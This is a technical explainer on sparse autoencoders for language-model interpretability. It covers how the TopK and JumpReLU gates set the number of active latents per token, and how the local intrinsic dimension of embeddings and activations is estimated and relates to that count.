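# Varying local dimension and the number of active latents per token in sparse autoencoders

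## Sparse autoencoders, active latents and local dimension

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long list that the SAE learns in training. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, train SAEs mostly on language models. They hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, and some do. For example, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, mention directions that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge and to Hebrew script.

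Some sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use the same small number of directions for every word of a text, while others use more for some words than for others. If the number varies, it is natural to make it depend on local dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the network's internal state can change around a given point.

### Activations, and why researchers decompose them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. At each layer, it computes a vector, called an activation, for each token position. In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model still used to test SAEs, this vector has 768 entries. The same token gets different activations in different texts because the layers mix in information from earlier tokens. SAE researchers often use activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

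Interpreting a network neuron by neuron is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons and letting the directions overlap a little. If concepts do lie along such directions, interpreting the network requires a list of directions longer than the list of neurons, and an SAE is one way to find such a list.

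The case for superposition is weaker in late 2026 than it was. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a model's MLP blocks (the parts of each layer made of ordinary neurons) give as sparse a description as SAEs do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

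These results concern neurons inside MLP blocks. A residual-stream activation sums the outputs of very many such neurons, so it still needs some kind of decomposition. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described SAEs as a valuable tool. The dispute doesn't remove the question of how many units one token needs, since inneratom-ai had to ask it about neurons too.

### The encoder, the decoder and the active count

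An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a vector $f$ of latent values, and the decoder turns those values back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

If $x$ has $n$ entries, $f$ has $M$ entries, and $M$ is much larger than $n$. Each entry belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE's hidden layer. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for every latent. Multiplying that row by $x$ and adding the latent's bias gives a single number, the pre-activation $\pi_i$. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the pre-activations to zero, and the choice of $\sigma$ is where SAE designs mainly differ. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of latent $i$, and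 all the directions together make up the dictionary. Multiplied out, the decoder is a plain sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_M d_M$$

Training adjusts the two matrices and the biases to make the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small over a large collection of activations. To make errors comparable between models, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, divide the squared error by the error of always predicting the mean activation, which amounts to dividing by the variance of the data. On this scale, 0 is perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than predicting the mean.

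A latent is part of the SAE, and this procedure doesn't guarantee that it matches a feature, in the sense of a concept or factor that the language model itself represents. A latent may capture a whole feature, part of one, or a blend of several.

A toy case with four entries and six latents shows the arithmetic. Let the first two directions be $d_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8)$, let $d_3$ to $d_6$ be the four coordinate axes in order, and let the decoder bias be zero. Take the activation $x = (1.7, 1.6, 0.6, 0.8)$. Then

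$$x = 2.0\,d_1 + 1.0\,d_2 + 0.5\,d_3 = (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) + (0.5, 0, 0, 0)$$

With only the four axes, the same activation would take four terms. A longer list of directions allows a shorter sum, which is why $M$ is larger than $n$.

A latent is active on a token when its value is above zero. The active count is the number of active latents on one token, here three, and the support is the set of those latents, here numbers 1, 2 and 3. In papers, the active count appears as $\|f(x)\|_0$, the "L0 norm" of $f$, and its mean over many tokens is the average L0. The average doesn't show how much the count varies from token to token. An SAE that activates 32 latents on every token has an average L0 of 32, and so does one that activates 4 on half of the tokens and 60 on the other half.

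### Rules that decide which latents stay active

Suppose the encoder gives the toy activation the six pre-activations 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.8. The ideal answer keeps only the largest three.

Early SAEs on language models used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$f_i = \max(0, \pi_i), \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

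The sum is the L1 norm of $f$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The number of active latents varies from token to token because it equals the number of positive pre-activations. In the example it is four, because the spurious 0.1 is also positive. Training could remove this false positive by lowering the latent's bias, but that would also make the latent's activation too small on tokens where it should be active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this trade-off to explain why ReLU is a poor gate.

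The L1 penalty also causes a distortion called shrinkage. Take one direction of unit length whose correct value is $a$. The SAE minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and setting the derivative to zero gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a latent whose correct value is 2.0 is set to 1.8, and one whose correct value is 0.5 is set to 0.3. Designers accept this because the number of active latents, which they would rather penalise, changes in steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Halving every latent value and doubling the length of every direction would also halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so trainers have to hold the directions at unit length or weight each value by the length of its direction.

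TopK drops the penalty and fixes the count:

$$f = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The function keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero, and the loss is only the squared error. With $k = 3$ it reconstructs the toy activation exactly. With $k = 2$ it drops the 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25, and with $k = 4$ it also keeps the 0.1. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU in their code, so a token could have fewer than $k$ active latents, but they note that the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive for reasonable choices of $k$.

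JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold $\theta_i$ of its own, which training adjusts:

$$f_i = \pi_i \, H(\pi_i - \theta_i)$$

Here $H$ is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 when it is negative. A pre-activation below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged. With all six thresholds at 0.3, the example again keeps 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train these SAEs with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the active count. Because $H$ has no useful slope, they estimate how the average loss over many tokens responds to a small shift in a threshold. The penalty is the same for a weak latent as for a strong one, so it does not shrink the active values. For a lone direction of unit length and correct value $a$, keeping the latent reduces the squared error by $a^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so it is best to keep it at full value whenever $a^2 > \lambda$.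 The threshold of 0.3 corresponds to $\lambda = 0.09$.

The number of active latents varies between tokens under JumpReLU, where a latent is active only if it clears its threshold. It also varies under BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number per token, $k$, across a batch (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*).

### Where TopK came from

Fixing the number of active latents predates SAEs for language models. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) studied what sparsity could do by itself, without the penalties, sampling steps and special activation functions that others were using. Their network computed its hidden units linearly, kept the $k$ largest and reconstructed the input from those. Selecting the $k$ largest was its only nonlinearity. On handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of toys (NORB), its features gave better classification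 than several rival methods.

Makhzani and Frey chose $k$ separately for each data set and found that it affected what the units learned. With $k = 100$ on the digits, the units learned small local fragments. With $k = 40$ they learned longer strokes, which worked better for a simple classifier. A low $k$ also caused a problem that the method still has. At $k = 15$, a few units were always selected early in training and kept being selected, while others were never trained. Makhzani and Frey fixed this by starting at $k = 100$ and gradually lowering it to 15 over the first half of training.

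They also proved that picking the $k$ largest units finds the right ones under a certain condition. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap (inner product) between any two directions in the dictionary, and let the input be an exact sum of $k$ directions, with strengths running from $z_1$ down to $z_k$. If $k\mu \le z_k / (2 z_1)$, the $k$ largest pre-activations belong to those $k$ directions. The condition is easier to meet when the directions are nearly perpendicular and the strengths are similar. The theorem assumes that $k$ is the true number of components in the input, which is not known for real data.

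Gao and colleagues at OpenAI brought the rule to language models in 2024, when ReLU with an L1 penalty was the common starting point. They scaled it up to an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. TopK let them set the number of active latents directly, whereas the L1 method required trying values of $\lambda$ until the number came out near the target. TopK also ended shrinkage, which they tested by freezing the dictionary and the support, then searching for the latent values that best reconstructed each activation. These values were higher on average than the encoder's in ReLU models, but showed no such upward bias in TopK models. The corrected values closed only part of the gap in error between ReLU and TopK, so shrinkage cannot fully explain ReLU's higher error.

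A sparse autoencoder can avoid shrinkage without fixing the number of active latents per token. A few weeks later, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with TopK on activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU's reconstructions were at least as good at the same average L0, and often slightly better. Gao and colleagues had already listed the fixed count among the limitations of their method. They wrote that forcing every token to use exactly $k$ latents was "likely suboptimal", and that ideally one would constrain only the average number.

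### Local dimension and stratified spaces

One reason to expect tokens to need different numbers of active latents is that local dimension can vary from point to point. For example, points could be scattered along a straight wire and over a flat sheet of paper that the wire pierces. Around a point on the wire, away from the paper, the local dimension is one because neighbouring points differ from it in only one direction. The local dimension is two around a point on the paper, away from the wire.

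Counting neighbours turns this into a measurement. If the points lie evenly in a region of dimension $d$, the number within a small radius $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on the wire and quadruples it on the paper. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, use the same relation in logarithmic form, where $v$ is the volume within the radius, estimated by counting points, and $K$ is a constant:

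$$\log v \approx \log K + d \log r$$

Local dimension is the slope of $\log v$ against $\log r$, after correcting for the curvature of the region.

Where the wire meets the paper, the number of neighbours within radius $r$ is $ar + br^2$, with one term from the wire and one from the paper. The slope lies between 1 and 2, and is 1.5 at the radius where the two terms are equal. Another common method, local principal component analysis, finds the directions in which nearby points vary most and counts the dominant ones. At the crossing it finds three, two along the paper and one along the wire, although no part of the figure is three-dimensional. Bendich, Gasparovic and colleagues (2016), in *Scaffoldings and Spines*, warn that several dominant directions may mean either one region of that dimension or two lower-dimensional regions that cross. An SAE needs no third direction at the crossing,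 since each point there lies on the wire or on the paper. A measured local dimension can therefore exceed the number of directions an SAE needs for a nearby activation.

A space with the same dimension everywhere and no such crossings is a manifold, and much work on high-dimensional data assumes that the data lie near one. The wire and paper together form a stratified space instead. Bendich and colleagues define this as a space made up of manifold pieces, called strata, which may have different dimensions and which fit together in a regular way. Here the strata are the paper without the crossing point, the two halves of the wire, and the crossing point itself, which has dimension zero. Some mathematicians use a stricter definition, which requires every piece to lie within or at the edge of the pieces of highest dimension. *Stratification learning* needs the looser definition for cases like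 this one. *Towards Stratification Learning through Homology Inference* (2010) gives a plane punctured by a line as an example that the stricter definition excludes. The looser definition is also more useful for activations, because nobody knows in advance how the pieces join.

### Dimension, features and latents

"The dimension" of activations can refer to several numbers. One is the number of entries in the vector, 768 for GPT-2 Small, which is only an upper bound on the dimension of the data. Another is a single estimate for a whole data set, which *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) notes can be produced by pooling local estimates. Pooling hides variation in local dimension. With 900 points on the wire and 100 on the paper, the average local dimension is 1.1, although each point has a local dimension of 1 or 2.

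The number of features present in one activation is distinct from both the local dimension and the number of active latents. In the toy sum $2.0\,d_1 + 1.0\,d_2 + 0.5\,d_3$, if all three strengths vary freely among nearby activations, the activations fill a three-dimensional region, and the local dimension, number of features and active count all equal three. If the strength of $d_3$ instead stays at 0.5 throughout the neighbourhood, the local dimension falls to two, but the third feature is still present and the SAE still needs a latent to represent it. This might happen if $d_3$ represents the language of the text and every nearby activation comes from French prose.

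A feature can also take up more than one direction. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week around a circle in a plane. A person would call the day of the week one concept. The circle is one-dimensional, but locating a point on it in the plane takes two coordinates.

Hindupur and colleagues conclude from these examples that a TopK SAE suits concepts that all have the same dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can activate different numbers of latents for different concepts. Their argument considers one concept at a time, but an activation in running text usually carries many. A mixture of simple and complicated concepts might have about the same total dimension on most tokens, in which case a fixed $k$ would do little harm. Whether it does is an empirical question, but there is some evidence of unevenness at the model's input. In *Token embeddings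 violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) found highly variable local dimension among the vectors that represent single tokens before any layer has acted on them. If activations deeper in the network are uneven in the same way, should a token from a low-dimensional region get as many latents as a token from a high-dimensional one?

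## Measurements of how local dimension differs between tokens

Researchers have measured local dimension on a model's input embeddings, the fixed vectors it looks up for each token before any layer runs, and on activations deeper in the model. The largest reported differences between tokens come from input embeddings, but an artefact explains much of this spread, at least in GPT-2. Local dimension seems to vary between activations too, although the size of the estimates depends heavily on the method.

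### Estimating dimension from volume growth

The volume-growth method estimates the local dimension $d$ using the relation from the previous section, in which the number of neighbours within distance $r$ is proportional to $r^d$. Suppose a point has 10 neighbours within distance 1. If it has 40 within distance 2, the count has grown by a factor of 4, so $d = \log 4 / \log 2 = 2$. If it has 80, the factor is 8, so $d = \log 8 / \log 2 = 3$.

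In their 2024 paper, Robinson and colleagues applied this to whole vocabularies. For each token, they sorted the distances to all other tokens in increasing order. The $k$-th distance is the radius that contains $k$ neighbours, so they plotted $\log k$ against the logarithm of that distance, fitted a line, and used its slope as the estimate of the dimension. On shapes of known dimension, the median estimate was 0.96 for a circle (true value 1) and 1.90 for the surface of a sphere (true value 2).

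They fitted the line only to a middle band of radii, because estimates at the smallest and largest radii can be misleading. Small radii contain few neighbours. When points are evenly spread, an estimate of the dimension $d$ from $k$ neighbours has a typical error of about $d/\sqrt{k}$. In a ten-dimensional region, that is about 3 with 10 neighbours and 0.3 with 1,000. Noise also distorts estimates most at small radii. For example, a wire looks three-dimensional at distances smaller than its thickness, and collecting more points does not change that.

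At larger radii, curvature bends the line. On a sphere of radius 1, with distances measured along the surface, the slope is about $2 - r^2/6$, so it drops to 1.83 by $r = 1$. A large radius can also include points from another stratum. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applied the method to a two-dimensional room with a one-dimensional corridor. At one singular point, where the space is not a manifold, the slope was still about 2, so the estimate alone would not have identified the point as singular.

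*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* calls the conflict between these errors the noise-curvature dilemma. Some researchers respond by estimating how many dimensions describe the data at a chosen scale, instead of the true dimension. That estimate may be more useful for SAEs, because an SAE always leaves some reconstruction error and does not need latents for variation smaller than that error.

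In high dimensions, a slight distortion of the distances can greatly change the estimated slope, because the neighbour count grows so quickly with the radius. In 50 dimensions, doubling the radius would multiply the count by about $10^{15}$, but GPT-2's vocabulary has only 50,257 tokens. Increasing the radius by just 19% would take the count from 10 neighbours to the entire vocabulary. In 400 dimensions, an increase of about 2% would be enough.

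### Input embeddings

In 2025, Robinson and colleagues based a statistical test on the volume-growth curve and ran it on every token of four open models. If the tokens near a given token lie on a manifold, the curve's slope should be constant at radii small enough for curvature not to matter. The test therefore rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token if the slope changes significantly over those radii.

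Their second hypothesis, the fiber bundle hypothesis, is looser. It allows each point of a space to have a copy of some extra space attached, which might represent noise. For example, the area of a narrow strip of paper within distance $r$ of a point grows as $r^2$ when $r$ is smaller than the strip's width, and roughly as $r$ beyond that. Under this hypothesis, the slope may fall as the radius grows, as it does here from 2 to 1, but it may never rise. They tested this separately at small and large radii, and counted a significant rise as a rejection of the hypothesis.

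| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Fiber bundle rejections (small, large radius) | Median dimension at small radius (middle half) | Median dimension at large radius (middle half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 | 389 (20 to 531) | 14 (8 to 32) |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 | 4,096 (all 4,096) | 11 (8 to 14) |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 | 48 (9 to 220) | 6 (5 to 9) |
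| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 | 108 (2 to 235) | 5 (2 to 145) |

About one token in a thousand leads to a rejection, which is about the rate that chance alone would produce at the significance threshold of 0.001 (50 rejections in 50,000 separate tests, or 32 in 32,000). Robinson and colleagues write that their p-values account for multiple testing, but if the correction does not cover the whole vocabulary, chance could explain most of the rejections. It could not explain all of them, because the smallest p-value in every model is below $3 \times 10^{-7}$.

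Robinson and colleagues describe the rejected tokens as mostly word fragments and tokens that can only begin a word. A few, such as "affect" and "monitor", have clearly different meanings or grammatical roles, which fits an older idea that words with several meanings sit at singular points. But the GPT-2 list also includes "playground", "Malaysian" and "Thankfully", which have no obvious feature in common.

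The estimates support varying dimension more strongly than the tests do. In the 2024 paper, Robinson and colleagues compared tokens that contain a digit with all other tokens. In GPT-2, the median dimension was 16 for the numeric tokens and 498 for the rest. The gap was much smaller in Llemma (7 and 10.5) and Mistral (3 and 6), and those models have only 44 and 31 numeric tokens, respectively.

The estimated dimension depends on the radius at least as much as on the token. Robinson and colleagues later summarised the Llemma result as strata of dimension 14 or less inside a space of 4,096 dimensions, but at small radii the estimate for the same embeddings was 4,096, the highest possible. Around the two Llemma tokens whose curves they plotted, the nearest hundred or so tokens all lay at the same distance, which makes the curve vertical there. They suspected an artefact such as rounding and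 left those neighbours out.

### A hub of short vectors

Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, found a more general cause. Many embedding tables contain a cluster, or hub, of unusually short vectors near the origin. In a high-dimensional space, two ordinary token vectors of length $\rho$ are usually close to perpendicular, so they are about $\rho\sqrt{2}$ apart, but each is only about $\rho$ from any hub vector. An ordinary token's nearest neighbours are therefore hub vectors, all at nearly the same distance. The number of neighbours within a given radius rises sharply over a very small range of radii, so the estimator returns a very high dimension.

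Quemy ran the released test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens before and after removing the shortest 10% of the vectors. At small radii, the median dimension fell from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82% to zero. At large radii, the median rose only from 46 to 57. The number of tokens at which the test rejected the manifold hypothesis fell from three to two. Chance alone would produce about four rejections if the test does not correct for the number of tokens tested.

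This undermines the small-radius figures for GPT-2, and perhaps the gap between its numeric and other tokens, since that comparison also used near neighbours. Quemy also split the tables of eleven models into regions of at most 800 tokens. Without the hub, the dimension of a typical region was within about 10% of the figure for the whole table. This is evidence against large regions of very different dimension in the input embeddings, although averages over hundreds of tokens can hide differences between individual tokens.

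### Recovering dimension from a model's outputs

The large-radius dimension has some independent support. Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, tried to recover the shape of Llemma's input embeddings without looking at them. They cleared the model's context, gave it a single token as a prompt and collected 30 tokens of response. At each of the 30 positions, they estimated the probabilities of the three most likely tokens. They used the resulting 90 numbers as the prompt token's coordinates, then measured local dimension among these points by volume growth.

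A theorem in the paper explains why this can work. If the embeddings lie within a manifold of dimension $d$, then for almost all models and almost all ways of measuring the outputs, more than $2d$ measurements are enough to preserve its topology, including its dimension. Robinson and colleagues took 28 as a safe upper limit for $d$, so they needed more than 56 measurements and had 90.

The recovered dimensions had a median of about 10 and matched the large-radius dimensions of the real embeddings, not the small-radius ones. Tokens with unusually few neighbours in the embeddings also had lower dimensions in the outputs, although sampling error pulled their estimates towards the median. So the large-radius differences between tokens seem to affect what the model does, while the small-radius dimension looks mostly like noise.

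### Activations inside the model

Measurements on input embeddings do not bear directly on SAEs, because researchers usually train SAEs on activations deeper in the model, which change with context, while input embeddings do not. Researchers who measure dimension in these deeper layers must first choose which vectors to include in the data set. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) points out that this is straightforward for an image model, which gives one vector per image at each layer, but not for a language model, which gives one per token. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at the final position has a special role because it can carry information about the whole text.

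In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) pooled tokens from all positions. In their main setting, they took 7,000 text sequences, sampled 60,000 token vectors from the last layer of the language model RoBERTa, and found the 128 nearest neighbours of each. They then estimated the dimension of each neighbourhood with TwoNN, which uses only the ratio between a point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. If points lie evenly in $d$ dimensions, the probability that this ratio exceeds $t$ is $t^{-d}$, so the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first for a quarter of points in two dimensions and an eighth in three.

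On a set of dialogues, the median local dimension was about 7, and the middle half of tokens lay between about 5.5 and 8. If the 128 ratios were independent, sampling error alone would spread the middle half over roughly 6.6 to 7.4. The ratios are not quite independent, but the observed range is three times as wide, so some of the variation between tokens is probably real. Adding a little random noise to the vectors left the mean dimension nearly unchanged, while adding more raised it by more than one. Ruppik and colleagues warn that the absolute values depend on the sample and neighbourhood size, and they use the method only to compare versions of one model.

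Much higher figures appear in Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*. They took 2,000 short English excerpts and, for each one, the activation at its last token. They found its 1,000 nearest neighbours among the last-token activations of 15,000 other excerpts and ran three estimators on each neighbourhood. One of them, a maximum-likelihood estimator, uses the distances to the neighbours, much as volume growth does. Another, expected simplex skewness, uses the angles between neighbours. For Pythia-6.9B, the means and standard deviations across excerpts were:

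| Layer | Estimate from distances | Estimate from angles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 ± 7 | 38 ± 13 |
| 16 | 27 ± 15 | 108 ± 43 |
| 31 | 21 ± 8 | 77 ± 24 |

At layer 16, the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of four on the same activations. The distance-based estimate is probably too low, since that method also gave a figure well below 100 on artificial data with a known dimension of 100. Estimates from both methods still vary widely between excerpts. With 1,000 neighbours, the sampling error of the distance-based estimate should be under one dimension, far less than the observed spread of 15.

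Local dimension also varies with properties of the text. Domenichelli and colleagues could predict about half of the variance in the angle-based estimate at Pythia's layer 16 from 46 measures of an excerpt's grammar, length and vocabulary. Technical prose with long words and many common nouns had low dimension, while informal or narrative text with many pronouns had high dimension. The title of a biochemistry paper scored 51, and a chatty sentence about rediscovering a love for bismuth scored 199. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found that items about longer time horizons had higher local dimension in all the models it tested.

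However, a neighbourhood of 1,000 out of 15,000 points is not very local, and Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show that the choice of neighbours can change what the estimate measures. Their data sets each had 10,000 activations taken at nouns, and they varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. With 25 nouns, each noun has 400 activations, which cluster together in the early and middle layers, so a point's 128 nearest neighbours are nearly all the same noun in other contexts. The estimate then measures how one noun's activations vary with context. With 1,000 nouns, each noun has only 10 activations, so most neighbours must be other nouns, and the estimate measures variation across the vocabulary.

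The switch begins when the neighbourhood size reaches the number of activations per noun, as Osman and colleagues predicted by counting and confirmed at neighbourhood sizes from 16 to 512. It can reverse a comparison, as when nouns had higher dimension than prepositions in ordinary text but lower dimension once both groups had the same number of distinct words. This is a problem for comparing tokens within one sample, because a common word has many copies of itself nearby and a rare word has few. Part of the spread in studies like that of Ruppik and colleagues may therefore come from word frequency.

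In *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, Li and Sarwate (2025) compared dimension with the number of directions used to rebuild a vector, which is closer to the question about SAEs. They took last-layer vectors for 3,000 texts, drawn equally from six sources such as film reviews, tweets and news, and trained seven small dictionaries on them, each with 32 directions. The number of directions a dictionary could use per vector ranged from 8 for the first to 32 for the last, in steps of 4. A gating network chose how much weight each dictionary got for each vector. Li and Sarwate then divided the vectors into five groups and counted the principal components needed to capture 75% of each group's variance.

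| Group | RoBERTa: dimension, directions used | Llama-3.2-1B: dimension, directions used | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: dimension, directions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15, 20.7 | 2, 18.4 | 4, 21.0 |
| 1 | 11, 20.2 | 16, 18.6 | 9, 17.0 |
| 2 | 10, 19.7 | 4, 11.7 | 3, 21.3 |
| 3 | 13, 20.5 | 16, 19.1 | 12, 20.4 |
| 4 | 5, 19.5 | 13, 17.1 | 8, 22.9 |

Li and Sarwate take the differences as support for a stratified space. The evidence for that is weak, because they fixed the number of groups at five in advance, and almost any division of a data set produces groups with different numbers of principal components. The second number in each cell, the number of directions used, is more informative. The gate could use between 8 and 32 directions, but it did not reliably use more for the groups with higher dimension. In RoBERTa, the number of directions rises with dimension across the groups,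 but only from 19.5 to 20.7, and a gate that weighted all seven dictionaries equally would use 20. In the DeepSeek model, the group of dimension 3 uses more directions than the group of dimension 12, and in Llama the group of dimension 2 uses more than the group of dimension 13.

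## How many latents a region of a given dimension needs

The gate in Li and Sarwate's experiment used barely more directions for groups of higher dimension. Whether that is a failure depends on how many directions a region of a given dimension needs. In the simplest case, where the region is flat and reconstruction must be perfect, an SAE needs one active latent per dimension. If some error is acceptable, a larger dictionary reduces that number. Other properties of the data can increase it without changing the dimension.

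### Flat regions

Suppose the activations in some region, measured from the decoder bias, fill part of an $m$-dimensional subspace. With a given set of $s$ active latents, the decoder can output only weighted sums of those latents' directions, so its outputs have at most $s$ dimensions. If $s$ is smaller than $m$, these outputs have no volume in $m$ dimensions, just as a line has no area. A finite dictionary has only finitely many such sets, so their combined outputs also have no volume and cannot fill the region. Almost every activation therefore needs at least $m$ active latents to be reconstructed exactly.

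An activation in an $m$-dimensional subspace needs at most $m$ active latents, as long as it is a non-negative combination of dictionary directions in that subspace. If the combination uses more than $m$ directions, they are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. Subtracting a multiple of that sum changes the latent values but not the activation, and the right multiple brings at least one value to zero while the others stay non-negative. Repeating this step leaves at most $m$ active latents.

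Because latent values cannot be negative, the dictionary needs extra directions, although the active count stays the same. On a line through the bias, one direction reaches only one side, so the SAE needs two opposite latents and activates one at a time. In $m$ dimensions, non-negative sums of $m$ independent directions cannot reach the negative of the directions' sum. Adding that negative as another direction makes the whole space reachable, so the minimum is $m+1$. *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets* (Hare, 2015) shows that a set of directions that reaches the whole space in this way, and would not if any were removed, has between $m+1$ and $2m$ members.

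A real encoder may need more latents than the minimum. Suppose a plane has three latent directions 120 degrees apart. Every point lies between two of them and can be reconstructed exactly from those two, so latent 1 must fall to zero as the activation turns towards direction 2 or direction 3. But its pre-activation is linear, and a linear function that is zero along both of those directions is zero on the whole plane. Four directions (east, north, west and south) avoid this problem, because each latent value is then the positive part of a coordinate or of its negative. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, note that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. They remove the need for such pairs with a version of TopK that keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero, whatever their sign.

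A flat region needs one more active latent than its dimension if extending it would not reach the decoder bias. With the bias at the origin, the points $(t, 1)$, with $t$ varying, form a one-dimensional line, but multiples of a single direction cross that line at most once. Almost every point on it therefore needs two active latents, one of which accounts for the offset. Similarly, a single point away from the bias has dimension zero and needs one latent.

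### Directions too weak to need a latent

An SAE can ignore variation smaller than its reconstruction error. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) derives the cut-off for an idealised model that divides the activations into regions, gives each region its own mean and directions, and is penalised by $\lambda$ for every direction it uses on an activation. The best such model keeps exactly those directions in which the region's variance exceeds $\lambda$. For example, if the variances are 5, 2, 0.3 and 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, it keeps the first two directions. The best number of directions therefore depends on the region's local dimension at the scale set by $\lambda$.

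A region can therefore have high dimension and a low active count. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a simple model in which an activation has one stable component plus random variation spread evenly over many other directions. Suppose the stable component is 1 and the variation has an average squared length of 1 over 100 directions. The variation then accounts for half of the squared length, but its standard deviation in each direction is only 0.1. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.3 is three standard deviations from zero, so even with latents for both signs, fewer than one of the 100 directions would be active on a typical token. Including the latent for the stable component, the active count is about one, although the local dimension is 100.

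The idealised model has two advantages over an SAE. It is given each region's mean, which an SAE has to build out of latents. It can also use different directions in each region, whereas an SAE uses one dictionary for all of them. But because the directions differ, the third value in one region is unrelated to the third value in another, which makes the values hard to interpret.

Some evidence suggests that using separate directions for each region suits real activations. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a test that sorted activations from a middle layer of GPT-2 into 256 clusters, each with 16 directions. Combining up to 16 clusters per activation explained 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for a single set of 256 directions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) proposes a full alternative to SAEs based on the same idea.

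### Fewer active latents, more directions

An SAE can also get by with fewer active latents than dimensions if it has many directions to choose from. Suppose activations lie in a plane, pointing equally often in every direction, and the dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced directions. With one active latent, the best choice is the nearest direction. If the activation is at an angle $\varphi$ from it, the latent captures a share $\cos^2\varphi$ of the squared length. The angle is equally likely to be anywhere between $-\pi/n$ and $\pi/n$, so the average share is

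$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

For $n = 4$ this is $1/2 + 1/\pi$, or 82%.

| Directions in the dictionary | Active latents | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 82% |
| 8 | 1 | 95% |
| 16 | 1 | 98.7% |
| 32 | 1 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 100% |

Four directions capture all of the data when two latents are active, and sixteen come close when only one is. In the second case, a researcher who looked only at the active count and the error might conclude that the data were one-dimensional. Covering a region with many narrow latents like this is called tiling.

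Tiling a region takes more latents as its dimension rises. With one active latent in $m$ dimensions, halving the error multiplies the number of directions by about $2^{(m-1)/2}$, which is 1.4 in a plane and about 23 in ten dimensions. A budget of one latent would reconstruct a line perfectly, so a shared budget favours some regions over others. Researchers have tested this with synthetic clusters of different dimensions.

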